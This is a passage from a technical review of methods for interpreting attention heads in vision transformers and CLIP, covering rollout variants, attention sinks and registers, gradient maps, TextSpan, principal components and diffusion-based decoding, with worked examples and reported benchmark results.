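$$T^{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = T^{2}T^{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The last layer's map gives the patch all of the CLS token's attention, but rollout gives the patch only 0.25. This is because half of the CLS token's final state comes from its own residual connection, and the other half comes from the patch token, which by then is half CLS information.

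The order of multiplication matters. Computing $T^{1}T^{2}$ instead would give the patch 0.5, because it would trace the layers in the wrong order.

Rollout depends on strong assumptions. It weights the residual connection and the attention layer equally, even if the attention layer adds a vector a tenth as long as the one already in the residual stream. It also ignores the feed-forward layers and the values, so attention to a token counts in full even if the token's value vector is close to zero. And because rollout uses nothing from the model's output, it produces the same map for an image whether the map is meant to explain the "dog" score or the "cat" score.

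Rollout averages the heads in each layer before multiplying across layers. This gives the same result as choosing one head from every layer, multiplying their attention matrices, and averaging the products over all possible choices. With 12 heads in each of 12 layers, there are $12^{12}$, or about 8.9 trillion, choices. Rollout weights them all equally, so its map can't be traced to any particular head.

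### Weighting heads by their gradients

In *GMAR* (2025), Jo, Jang and Park replace the plain average with a weighted one. They compute the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the attention layers, split it by head, and measure the size of each head's share. They measure size either as the sum of the absolute values (L1) or as the square root of the summed squares (L2). They then divide each head's size by the total over all heads to get its weight, so two heads with gradient sizes of 3 and 1 would get weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

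A head's weight depends only on the size of its effect on the class score, so a head that lowers the score gets as much weight as one that raises it equally strongly. The published pseudocode also uses one set of head weights for all layers, so head 3 has the same weight in layer 1 as in layer 12.

Jo, Jang and Park tested the method on a ViT-Large model they had fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of 64 × 64 pixel images in 200 classes. They used four measures. Average drop is the percentage fall in the model's confidence when its input is limited to what the map highlights, and average increase is the percentage of images on which confidence rises instead. Insertion and deletion track the class probability as pixels are added or removed in the order given by the map.

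| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher) | Insertion (higher) | Deletion (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 25.78 | 46.2 | 11.97 | 12.17 |
| GMAR, L1 | 23.93 | 56.1 | 12.15 | 10.62 |
| GMAR, L2 | 22.13 | 55.9 | 12.16 | 10.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.61 | 65.8 | 10.75 | 10.09 |

GMAR beat rollout on all four measures, but Grad-CAM, an older gradient method from convolutional networks, did better than both on average increase and deletion.

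GMAR's advantage over rollout disappeared when the same researchers compared the two methods on 800 ImageNet photographs for their 2026 paper. For ViT-Large, GMAR scored 0.565 on deletion and rollout 0.564, while rollout was slightly ahead on insertion, at 0.694 against 0.686. In three smaller models, the two were within 0.005 of each other on both measures. The fine-tuning or the small images may explain the earlier gains.

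That paper also measured how much each map changed when the researchers switched the target from the predicted class to the runner-up. The change rounded to zero for both methods. Rollout ignores the class, so its map can't change. GMAR's weights do depend on the class, so its result suggests that reweighting the heads barely altered the ranking of the patches.

Jo and colleagues' newer method weights tokens rather than heads. At every layer, it multiplies the attention table by each patch's Grad-CAM score, then rescales the rows. For ViT-Large, this improved rollout's deletion score from 0.564 to 0.398 and its insertion score from 0.694 to 0.798. But Grad-CAM alone scored 0.383 and 0.795, so most of the gain probably came from the patch scores.

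The published GMAR pseudocode also differs from standard rollout by multiplying each new layer on the right and adding the identity after the multiplication instead of before it. In the two-token example, with equal head weights and an identity term of 1, this recursion would give a CLS row of (1, 2), assigning the patch two-thirds of the total instead of a quarter. The code used for the experiments may not follow the pseudocode exactly, but such details can alter a map as much as the choice of head weights.

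### Filtering each head before merging

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, keep the heads separate for longer. Their method, Rollout FEM, multiplies the tables of same-numbered heads across the layers, giving one result per head number:

$$\hat A_h = \prod_{l=1}^{L}\bigl(A_h^{\,l} + I\bigr).$$

It then sets each entry to 1 if it is at least $K$ standard deviations above that table's mean, and to 0 otherwise. Finally, it adds up the filtered tables, weighting each by the largest value in $\hat A_h$. A head with flat attention therefore can't blur the map from a head with a few strong peaks.

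Ayyar and colleagues compared the maps with the model's predictions and with records of human attention. MexCulture, a dataset of Mexican buildings, includes eye-tracking data for 284 photographs. For SALICON, which has several objects in each scene, they used mouse-pointing records for 1,000 images.

| Measure | MexCulture: rollout | MexCulture: Rollout FEM | SALICON: rollout | SALICON: Rollout FEM |
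|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human attention | 0.410 | 0.450 | 0.550 | 0.603 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.848 | 0.867 | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.345 | 0.323 | 0.324 | 0.323 |

The maps matched human attention better on both datasets, and the method took only about a millisecond longer per image than rollout. On SALICON, though, the insertion and deletion scores hardly changed. A filter that removes scattered speckles can make a map look more like human gaze without making it a better account of the model. The method both changes how heads are combined and adds a threshold, so these comparisons can't separate the two effects.

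Multiplying same-numbered heads is hard to justify. Head 3 in one layer has no special connection to head 3 in the next, because every head reads from and writes to the same residual stream. Renumbering the heads within a layer, along with their weights, would leave the model's output unchanged, but Rollout FEM would multiply different tables and could draw a different map. The numbering determines which 12 of the 8.9 trillion routes it uses.

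The final weights could also favour the wrong heads. With 12 layers and 197 tokens, the published formula gives a largest value in $\hat A_h$ of about 22 if the heads in a chain spread their attention evenly. If they always attend to one fixed token, the largest value is 4,096, and that token easily passes the filter. Rare, strong attention may mark an important object, as Ayyar and colleagues assume, but it may also mark an attention sink.

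### A direct test of head pooling

Rammohan and colleagues found that smaller self-supervised ViTs often place more of their attention on the main object than larger ones. One possible reason was that averaging blurs the map more in a model with more heads, and ViT-G has 24 heads while ViT-S has six. They then compared four ways of pooling the 24 heads in the last layer of a 1.1-billion-parameter DINOv2 ViT-G.

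Averaging attention maps tends to blur them. Entropy measures how widely attention is spread, and the entropy of an average map is never lower than the average entropy of the individual maps. Rammohan and colleagues therefore tried an entropy-weighted mean, the maximum, and the mean of only the six lowest-entropy heads, as well as the plain mean.

Each map was tested on Spawrious, a set of dog images whose backgrounds are misleading clues to the breed. A program cropped two squares from each 224-pixel-wide image, one 64 pixels wide and the other 32, around the areas with the most attention. A smaller model, ViT-S, turned the crops into vectors, and a simple classifier used them to predict the breed.

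| Pooling over the 24 heads | Attention in the top 10% of patches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 86.3% |
| Entropy-weighted mean | 0.51 | 86.3% |
| Maximum | 0.58 | 85.0% |
| Mean of six lowest-entropy heads | 0.72 | 85.7% |

Both columns come from the same model and dataset version. Keeping only the six most concentrated heads raised the share of attention in the top patches from 50% to 72%, but accuracy fell slightly. The increase in concentration is unsurprising because the heads were selected for it. Rammohan and colleagues report that the sharper maps concentrated on things other than the foreground object.

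The small differences in accuracy don't mean that the maps are interchangeable. A 64-pixel crop covers about 8% of the image, so maps that differ on individual patches can still lead to the same crop. The classifier can also identify a dog's breed from only part of the dog. A map that combined several unrelated heads could pass this test without accurately representing any of them.

Other choices had larger effects. When ViT-S turned the crops into vectors, choosing those crops by ViT-S attention gave 91.0% accuracy, 4.7 points more than choosing them by ViT-G attention with mean pooling. Rammohan and colleagues also tested the choice of layer. They used ImageNet photographs with marked objects to find the layer that best located the object, then used that layer on their five test datasets. In the 60 cases where this was not the last layer, it outperformed the last layer in 40 and did worse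 in 19.

### Attention sinks and register tokens

Attention sinks explain some of the problems with large models. Lu and colleagues studied them in a CLIP model with 24 layers and 14-pixel patches, and called them massive tokens because their vectors were exceptionally long. In layers 9 and 10, counting from zero, these tokens mostly attended to themselves and the CLS token. In layers 11 to 13, they drew a large share of the attention from all tokens.

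When Lu and colleagues masked the strongest sink inside the model and reran the layers, another patch took its place, and masking that one led to a third. The replacements appeared in a roughly fixed order. A researcher who only wants a clearer picture is better off removing the sinks from the finished map, because masking them during the computation changes the attention pattern the map is supposed to show.

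Lu and colleagues call a token a sink if the CLS token attends to it at least as much as to itself. This rule uses attention averaged over heads, so some heads may not attend to the sink. The rule could also miss a token that is a sink in one head if the other heads give it little attention.

Averaging attention maps over queries exaggerates sinks. Suppose each of 196 patches gives 40% of its attention to one shared sink and 60% to a different partner patch. In the average map, the sink gets 0.4 and each partner gets only $0.6/196$, or about 0.003. The sink therefore looks about 130 times brighter than any partner, although every patch attends more to its partner than to the sink.

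Subtracting each patch's average received attention from every row would remove the sink and reveal the partners. It would also hide a patch that every other patch attended to because of its content, such as a bird's head. To help distinguish a sink from such a patch, one could check whether the token's vector is unusually long, or whether the token still attracts attention when the image content there changes.

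Darcet and colleagues proposed adding register tokens during training in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. Lu and colleagues credit this with reducing the number of massive tokens, but note that it doesn't remove all the artefacts. Rammohan and colleagues compared models with and without registers on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs with a box around each bird. In the last layer of a DINOv2 ViT-G, the patch with the most attention was outside the box in more than 80% of images without registers, and inside it in 82% with them. But ViT-S located the birds well either way.

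Registers clean up the map partly by absorbing attention. In the ViT-G with registers, 41% of the CLS token's attention went to them at layer 32, where the model located the birds best. By the last layer, layer 40, this had risen to 55%, and the patches' share had fallen to 40%. Over the same layers, the share of patch attention that fell inside the box around the bird dropped by 13 points.

CLIP models were less predictable. In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an open reproduction of CLIP, 48% of the attention in the last layer fell inside the bird's box, but the brightest patch fell there in only 16.6% of images. A few patches outside the box may have drawn very strong attention, as a sink would, though Rammohan and colleagues didn't trace the cause in this model. If the colours are scaled to the brightest patch, the bird could appear to receive almost no attention when it actually receives nearly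 half. Training data also made a large difference. Two CLIP models with the same architecture and objective, trained on different image collections, put the brightest patch on the bird in 81.5% and 17.2% of images.

### Gradient maps and unstated choices

Grad-CAM avoids some of these problems by estimating how features affect a chosen class's score. In a convolutional network, it averages the gradient of the class score over each channel's map to get a weight for that channel. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero.

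A ViT has no single equivalent of a channel. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six places in a layer from which the maps could come, including the attention tables, the head outputs and the output of the feed-forward layer. One option treats each head's CLS row as a channel, which for $P$ patches gives

$$\alpha_h = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{h}_{\text{CLS},j}}, \qquad m_j = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_h \alpha_h A^{h}_{\text{CLS},j}\Bigr),$$

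where $y$ is the class score and $m_j$ is the brightness of patch $j$. Unlike GMAR's weights, $\alpha_h$ can be negative, so a head can count against the class.

However, these head weights depend on the arbitrary split of a constant between a head's value bias and the layer's output bias. Moving part of the constant from one to the other shifts every gradient in the CLS row by the same amount. If the gradients for two patches are 3 and −1, their mean is 1. After a shift of −2, they are 1 and −3, with a mean of −1, so a head that counted in favour of the class now counts against it. Two models that always make the same predictions could therefore produce different heat maps.

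A common alternative is to use the layer's normalised input tokens as the maps. Wall and colleagues note that pytorch-grad-cam, a widely used library, does this. All the heads in the layer read the same normalised tokens, so the map can't show what any single head does. Implementations also have to avoid the final patch tokens in models that use only the CLS token, because those patch tokens have zero gradients.

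Readers often can't tell which version they are looking at. Wall and colleagues searched more than 550 papers and found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to ViTs. Most did not fully describe how they had adapted the method, either in equations or in implementation details. The audit covers every part of the adaptation, from the source of the features to the reshaping of the map, and head pooling is only one part.

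Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, designed a gradient method for CLIP that also uses the values. It explains the match between an image and a phrase by giving patch $i$ the score

$$\lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{i,c},$$

where $v_{i,c}$ is coordinate $c$ of the patch's value, $w_c$ measures how strongly that coordinate of the attention layer's output affects the match, and $\lambda_i$ measures the patch's spatial importance. The sum estimates what the patch would contribute if it received all the attention. This makes the map specific to the phrase, so "dog" and "frisbee" can highlight different parts of the same photograph.

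If $\lambda_i$ were the ordinary attention weight, the score would approximate the patch's actual contribution. Zhao and colleagues found CLIP's attention too sparse for useful maps, so they replaced it with a looser measure that covers more regions. The new measure makes the object easier to see, but it can highlight patches that the CLS token barely attended to.

Their derivation also pools the heads before applying softmax, which is easy to miss. It writes attention as a single softmax of dot products between full-width query and key vectors. In a layer with several heads, each dot product is the sum of those from the individual heads. Suppose one head has logits of 4 and 0 for two patches and another has 0 and 4. Each head alone would put almost all its attention on one patch, but the summed logits are 4 and 4, so the pooled softmax weights the patches equally. Zhao and colleagues examined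 this issue in an extended version of the paper, adding an ablation on how the separate heads influence the explanation.

### Choosing the clearest head

Showing a single head avoids averaging but introduces selection bias. If a researcher shows the head with the clearest map out of all the heads, the figure is mostly evidence that such a head exists. Suppose each of 12 heads independently has a 10% chance of producing a map that happens to outline the object. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.9^{12}$, or about 72%. With 144 heads, it is almost certain.

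The clarity of an attention map is also a poor guide to its relevance. In Rammohan and colleagues' test, the six heads with the lowest entropy had the most concentrated maps, but cropping by their average gave slightly lower accuracy than cropping by the average of all 24 heads. A head with a clear map may also have little effect on the prediction, and determining this requires intervening on the model.

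The simplest remedy is to show all the heads in the layer as small maps on the same colour scale and print beside each map the share of attention that went to the CLS token and any registers. If there is room for only one head, the researcher can choose it using one set of photographs and show its maps for another. A head that outlined the object by luck in the first set is unlikely to do so in the second.

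## Reading a head's output in words and generated images

An attention map can show where a head attends but not what information it passes on. That information is easier to interpret in CLIP than in most networks, because the image encoder's final vector lies in the same space as the caption vectors. Researchers can project a head's output into that space and compare it with any phrase, or feed it to an image generator and look at the resulting picture.

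### CLIP's image vector as a sum

By the end of the network, the CLS token's residual stream holds its starting vector plus everything the layers have added to it. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore write the image vector as

$$M(I) = P z^{0} + \sum_{l} P a^{l} + \sum_{l} P m^{l},$$

where $z^{0}$ is the CLS token's starting vector, $a^{l}$ and $m^{l}$ are what the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $l$ add to it, and $P$ is the projection into the shared space. Each attention term splits further by head $h$ and source token $i$:

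$$P a^{l} = \sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = P\bigl(A^{l,h}_{\text{CLS},i}\; x_i^{l}\, W_{OV}^{l,h}\bigr).$$

A ViT-L/14 has 24 layers of 16 heads and processes each image as 257 tokens, so splitting its output by head and token gives 98,688 vectors of 768 numbers. The dot product with a phrase's embedding splits the same way, so each head contributes a separate amount at each patch to the match with "a red bird".

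The formula leaves out a layer normalisation just before the projection. For a final CLS state $x$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. Gandelsman and colleagues run the image through the model, record $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and treat them as fixed. They merge the scaling factor into $P$ and divide the remaining offset equally among the $c_{i,l,h}$ terms. The equal division is a convention, since nothing in the model assigns the offset to particular heads. The sum is exact for the image in question, but $\sigma$ depends on every component, so removing one head would also rescale what the others contribute.

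Most of the terms have little direct effect. In an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced everything the feed-forward layers add directly to the image vector with its average over ImageNet, and accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same for all the attention layers before the last four also changed accuracy little, but including the last four reduced it drastically. They therefore studied only the 64 heads in those four layers.

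This test measures only direct effects, so the early layers may still matter through the late heads that read their output.

### Summing over tokens or over heads

Adding up the terms over tokens gives one vector for each head and image, which can show what the head contributes overall. Adding them up over layers and heads instead gives one vector for each token, and the dot products with a phrase form a heat map. CLIP itself adds these terms, so the sums are less arbitrary than a maximum or a norm would be. They can still hide cancellation, as in this invented example of contributions to the match with "red":

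| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Sum over patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Head B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum over heads | 4 | −2 | 2 |

If we sum over patches, head A seems unrelated to redness, even though it makes the two largest contributions. Summing over heads instead gives a map showing that patch 1 contributes positively to "red" and patch 2 negatively, but the map doesn't show that head A causes the difference.

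A map of these contributions includes the values and depends on the phrase, unlike a map of attention weights. Gandelsman and colleagues tested such maps on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. They used the correct class name as the phrase and subtracted the average map over all class names.

| Map | Pixels classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Rollout | 60.6% |
| Raw attention | 65.7% |
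| Grad-CAM | 70.3% |
| Contributions summed over heads | 75.2% |

The test gives higher scores to maps that outline the object. If the model partly relied on the background, a map that accurately showed this would score lower.

Keeping heads and patches separate gives a map for each head. In a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the phrase with the largest coefficient for one late head was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches that contributed most to it were on the tower. As with attention maps, the information in the tokens for those patches may have come from elsewhere in the image.

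### TextSpan

To describe a head without choosing a phrase beforehand, Gandelsman and colleagues introduced an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts with the head's output vectors for many images, each already summed over tokens, and a pool of candidate texts. After projecting the text vectors onto the space that the head's outputs span, it proceeds as follows:

1. Take the dot product of every text with the head's output for every image.
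2. Select the text whose dot products vary most across the images.
3. Remove that text's direction from all the head outputs and all the text vectors.
4. Repeat until there are enough texts.

The third step prevents the list from filling up with synonyms. Suppose a head's outputs for four images are (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1), and the pool has three texts:

| Text | Vector | Variance, first round | Vector after removing "red" | Variance, second round |
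|---|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | (1, 0) | **16** | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "crimson" | (0.8, 0.6) | 10.6 | (0, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| "round" | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | **1** |

TextSpan selects "red" and then "round". Without the removal, it would select "crimson" second, which would mostly repeat the first result. Even with the removal, it would select "crimson" second if the pool did not include "round", and "crimson" would then label a direction that has nothing to do with colour. From the second text onwards, each label describes only what remains of its vector, which may not be the part that gives the phrase its ordinary meaning.

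The method selects texts by variance, so unlike a ranking by norm, it ignores any part of the head's output that is constant across images. It also ignores sign, so a text can lead the list because some images score far above average on it, because others score far below, or both.

Gandelsman and colleagues built the main pool of 3,498 texts by asking ChatGPT for general image descriptions, then for more of the kinds that had proved useful, such as colours and letters. To check how much the selected texts capture, they replaced each late head's output with its projection onto 60 texts and everything else with its average. The model's accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 72.77%.

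That figure is weak evidence that the texts are meaningful. Each head has only 64 internal dimensions, so 60 independent directions span almost everything it can output. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) found that heads in the last four layers of an OpenCLIP ViT-L need 60 to 62 dimensions each, on average, to explain 99% of the variance in their outputs. Better evidence is that ChatGPT's descriptions gave higher accuracy than pools of common English words or random vectors at every list size from 10 to 60.

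### Heads with and without a clear role

For some heads, the first few texts clearly belong together. These examples come from Gandelsman and colleagues' results for ViT-L/14, with layers and heads numbered from zero:

| Head | Some of its first five texts | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" | Shape |
| Layer 22, head 11 | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" | Colour |
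| Layer 21, head 11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" | Location |
| Layer 23, head 10 | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "An image of the number 3" | Counting |
| Layer 21, head 4 | "An image with dogs", "A picture of a bridge", "A photo with the letter R" | None apparent |

Even the clear labels are approximate. Most of the first five texts for the colour head concern greys, sepia and white, while other heads in layers 21 and 22 have texts that mention yellow, orange, pink and purple. The counting head's texts refer to both the number of objects and written numbers. Basile and colleagues found that this head also stood out on the digit datasets MNIST and SVHN, so counting may be only part of what it does.

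Gandelsman and colleagues checked the labels by retrieving the photographs whose head outputs best matched each text, and in most cases the photographs fitted the text. They also ranked photographs by how closely a head's output matched its output for a given image. For an image of a black-and-white subject, the nearest photographs for a colour head showed other black-and-white objects, while those for the counting head showed two objects. These searches support the labels, but they return only the strongest matches and so can miss a head's weaker responses.

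The number of heads judged to have a clear role depends heavily on who judges them. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT five hand-labelled heads as examples and asked it to label the other heads in the last four layers. They then counted the heads for which at least three of the first five texts fitted the label. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) repeated the exercise with three language models as judges and counted a text only if all three agreed it fitted.

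| Model and training data | Human judges, at least 3 of 5 fit | Language models, at least 3 of 5 fit | Language models, all 5 fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 43.7% | 75.0% | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 14.5% | 62.6% | 22.9% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 35.4% | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | 16.6% | 77.1% | 27.1% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 45.3% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 56.2% | 84.4% | 32.8% |

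For the LAION-trained ViT-B/16, the share of heads passing the same threshold rose from 17% to 77%. In a separate check of 100 texts from each of up to three models, humans largely agreed with the language models, so the judges alone may not explain the gap. The labels may also have changed between the two studies.

 One of the researchers carried out that check alone.

Some of the labels are also so broad that almost any text in the pool would fit them. Several heads for which all five texts fitted are labelled "Descriptions", "Descriptive" or "Visual", so even the strictest column probably overstates how many heads have a specific role.

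Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three reasons why a head may seem to have no role. It may have no coherent function, the pool may lack the right texts, or the head may have a clear function only in combination with others. TextSpan can't tell these apart because it always returns the best texts available. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* avoids one of these problems.

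That 2026 paper separates heads that respond mainly to written words from heads that respond to visual content, based on how tightly their activations cluster in CLIP's space. This method doesn't need a text pool of concepts, but it describes each head much more coarsely.

Any label of this kind also covers only what the head adds at the CLS token, and only the part of it that reaches the image vector directly. The labels still have practical uses. For example, Gandelsman and colleagues removed location heads to make a bird classifier rely less on the background.

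### Principal components of a head

Principal component analysis is another way to choose directions in a head's output, and it needs no text pool. It uses only the outputs, starting with the direction along which they vary most, so it also works for models without a text encoder. Basile and colleagues applied it to five large vision models, using 80,000 ImageNet photographs.

On average, the first principal component explained about half of the variance in a head's output in the earliest layers, but only about a tenth in late layers. The late outputs also lay on curved surfaces within the space they spanned. In the last layer of OpenCLIP ViT-L, a linear method needed about 60 dimensions per head, while a method that allows for curvature estimated 19. Any list of directions, whether texts or principal components, may therefore need several entries to describe one curved pattern.

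Basile and colleagues also showed that TextSpan is closely related to simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, an older signal-processing method that approximates a set of signals with a few entries from a fixed dictionary. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes Head Pursuit, a version for text-generating models that uses the model's own output vocabulary as the dictionary.

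To see whether TextSpan mostly describes the first principal component, Basile and colleagues found five texts for that component alone and compared them with TextSpan's five. They measured agreement in standard deviations from the average similarity between TextSpan's choices and the whole pool. A head whose texts were all letters of the alphabet scored 4.93, with nearly identical lists, while a scenery head in layer 20 scored 0.02. This means that some heads have a role that lies largely along one direction, while others have a role spread over several.

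A head's components also depend on the images. Basile and colleagues compared each head's components on ImageNet with those on 13 other image datasets, including random noise. Early heads had almost the same components everywhere, but in the last layers only a few heads per dataset closely matched their ImageNet components. The greyscale head's components, for example, differed sharply between ImageNet and a set of black-and-white sketches. A label derived from ImageNet may not describe what a late head does on sketches or satellite images.

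Their method ResiDual uses the components to adapt a model to a new task. For a head output $X$ with mean $\mu$ and principal directions $\Phi$, it computes

$$X' = \Phi^{-1}\,\text{diag}(\lambda)\,\Phi\,(X-\mu)^{\top},$$

where training sets one weight in $\lambda$ for each component and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This can strengthen one part of a head while suppressing another. On ten classification datasets, OpenCLIP ViT-L averaged 70% accuracy without changes, 84% with one trained weight per head, and 91% with weights for the main components of each head. The last version has about 13,200 trainable weights instead of 384, so extra flexibility explains some of the gain. Still, the result fits the view that a single head often mixes useful and irrelevant directions.

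### Splitting heads by neuron

In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) divide heads more finely in a CLIP model built on ResNet, a convolutional network. The model ends with a single attention layer, which pools the image into one vector. Each head in that layer takes the outputs of the last convolutional neurons as input, so its contribution splits into one part per neuron.

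If $z_i^{n}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at position $i$, and $w^{n,h}$ is that neuron's row in head $h$'s OV matrix, the pair contributes

$$r^{n,h}(I) = \Bigl(\sum_i A_{\text{CLS},i}^{h}\, z_i^{n}\Bigr)\, w^{n,h}.$$

The bracket is a single number and the row is the same for every image, so a neuron-head pair can move the output along only one line. Bu and Gandelsman confirmed this by replacing each pair's contribution with a single direction found from data, which left ImageNet accuracy at its original 70.7%. Summed over all 48 heads, a neuron's contribution can combine up to 48 such directions. Accuracy fell to 66.9% with only one direction per neuron and to 70.0% with four.

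Pooling is much simpler for a pair than for a whole head. The norm of a whole head's output can mix unrelated functions, but the norm of a pair's output measures only how far that output moves along one line. Most pairs also have little effect on accuracy. Keeping a fixed 20% of them and replacing the rest with their averages lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points.

A single direction can still have more than one meaning. Bu and Gandelsman found that the top photographs for some pairs mixed unrelated subjects, although tightly clustered photographs were far more common for pairs than for neurons. In one case, a neuron responded to butterflies in general, while its pair with head 21 responded most strongly to clothing with butterflies on it.

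Text labels did not capture this distinction. The pair's direction matched "butterfly" much better than "butterfly clothing", and only the photographs showed the narrower theme. Labels for a whole head can instead suggest no obvious role, as when TextSpan described head 21 as "slr", "vantage" and "jetta".

### The Diffusion Steering Lens

Some visual properties are hard to put into words, so in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) turn a head's output into a picture. They use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They chose Kandinsky 2.2 because it generates images from the vectors of a CLIP encoder, ViT-bigG/14, which has 48 layers with 16 heads each.

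An earlier method, the Diffusion Lens, generates images from the residual stream partway through a network. In this encoder, the images began to resemble the input photograph at around layer 30. But when the method was applied to single heads, it often produced similar images that had little to do with the photograph. One head's output is a small part of what the decoder normally receives.

The Diffusion Steering Lens amplifies that part. It compares the head's output $x$ for the photograph with its output $x^*$ for an image of random noise, and exaggerates the difference:

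$$x_{\text{new}} = x^* + \alpha\,(x - x^*), \qquad \alpha = 100.$$

It also replaces the outputs of all later heads and feed-forward layers with their values for the noise image. The exaggerated vector then can't change those outputs, so the picture reflects only the head's direct contribution. The diffusion model then decodes the final vector in 25 steps.

Suppose the rest of the residual stream has length 10 and the head's difference has length 0.5. Without amplification, the difference is a twentieth as long as the rest. With $\alpha = 100$, it is five times as long and largely determines the direction of the final vector. The last layer normalisation then removes most of the information about length, so increasing $\alpha$ further has little effect. This may be why Takatsuki and colleagues found the pictures noisy at low values of $\alpha$ but stable when $\alpha$ was above 10.

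Amplification also hides how much the head contributed. A head that barely changes the image vector can produce as vivid a picture as one that dominates it, much as stretching the colour scale can make weak attention look strong. Printing the length of $x - x^*$ beside each picture would show the size of the head's contribution.

Activation maximisation shows what could strongly activate a head, whereas the Diffusion Steering Lens starts with a real photograph and shows what the head contributed when the model processed it. The lens decodes the head's whole output vector, so it doesn't need a norm, a maximum or a projection to reduce that vector to a target score. But each result applies to only one photograph, so finding a head's general role requires comparing the generated images for many photographs.

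### Checking the generated pictures

Takatsuki and colleagues first tested whether heads whose generated pictures resembled the input mattered more to the output. They removed heads one at a time and measured how much the image vector changed. Removing a head whose picture closely matched the input tended to change the vector more, although some of these heads had little effect, perhaps because later layers compensated. The relationship was weaker with the original Diffusion Lens.

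For a second test, the researchers pasted an object such as a flower onto ImageNet photographs. They used a vision-language model to classify whether the main subject of each head's generated image was a flower. They then removed the heads whose images showed flowers, working back from the last layer. This moved the image vector towards the vector of the original photograph, almost as far as when they chose heads directly by the effect of removing them. Removing the same number of other heads from each layer worked less well.

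The tests used only eight ImageNet photographs. They were also coarse, because any generated picture of a flower would pass, whatever its colour, species or setting. They suggest that the method can identify heads that carry information about a flower, but they don't show that the details of a generated picture come from the head.

Many of those details may come from the decoder. A diffusion model has learned what photographs usually look like and produces a complete scene even from partial information. If a head contributes only stripes, the decoder might draw a zebra. The amplified vector may also be unlike any the decoder was trained on. Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge that the steering may alter the content and that the decoder can introduce artefacts.

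Decoding the same vector several times with different starting noise would help to separate what comes from the head from what the decoder adds. If the stripes remain but the zebra becomes a shirt or a tent, the stripes are more likely to come from the head. Some of the decoder's additions could still appear every time, because it may strongly associate stripes with zebras. Decoding random vectors of the same length would show which subjects the decoder tends to draw regardless of its input. Takatsuki and colleagues also plan a comparison based on TextSpan, in which the pictures from a supposed colour head should change when the photograph's colours change, but not when only its shapes do.

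## Reading a head from its weights

The scores, maps and word lists so far come from running images through the model, so each requires combining results over tokens or images. A head's weights are the same for every image, so analysing them directly avoids pooling over images, queries and tokens. The product $W_{OV}$ describes what the head can write, and $W_{QK}$ describes which tokens it can match. Neither depends on the arbitrary choice of axes inside the head. Researchers still have to decide how many directions to examine and how to label them.

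### Splitting the weights into directions

The standard tool is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts. For a head with 64 internal dimensions,

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad h_i = \sum_k \sigma_k \Bigl(\sum_j A_{ij}\,(x_j\cdot u_k)\Bigr) v_k^{\top} .$$

Each part has a reading direction $u_k$, a writing direction $v_k$ and a strength $\sigma_k$, called its singular value. If $\sigma_1$ is 2 and a token with 3 units along $u_1$ receives all the attention, the head writes 6 units along $v_1$. The reading directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the writing directions.

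Researchers usually look at the parts with the largest singular values first. Keeping only the top few gives the closest approximation to the matrix possible with that number of parts, but it may poorly approximate what the head does on real images. Suppose two parts have singular values of 10 and 1, while typical tokens have 0.1 units along the first reading direction and 5 along the second. The head then writes 1 unit along the first writing direction and 5 along the second.

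Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of each token's coordinates, so the head can't read anything that adds the same amount to all of them. The supplement to *From Weights to Concepts* removes this unused direction from the weights before the decomposition. The product of two weight matrices leaves out the biases. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025), which studies language models, adds a constant coordinate to every token so that the matrices can include them.

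### Turning a direction into words

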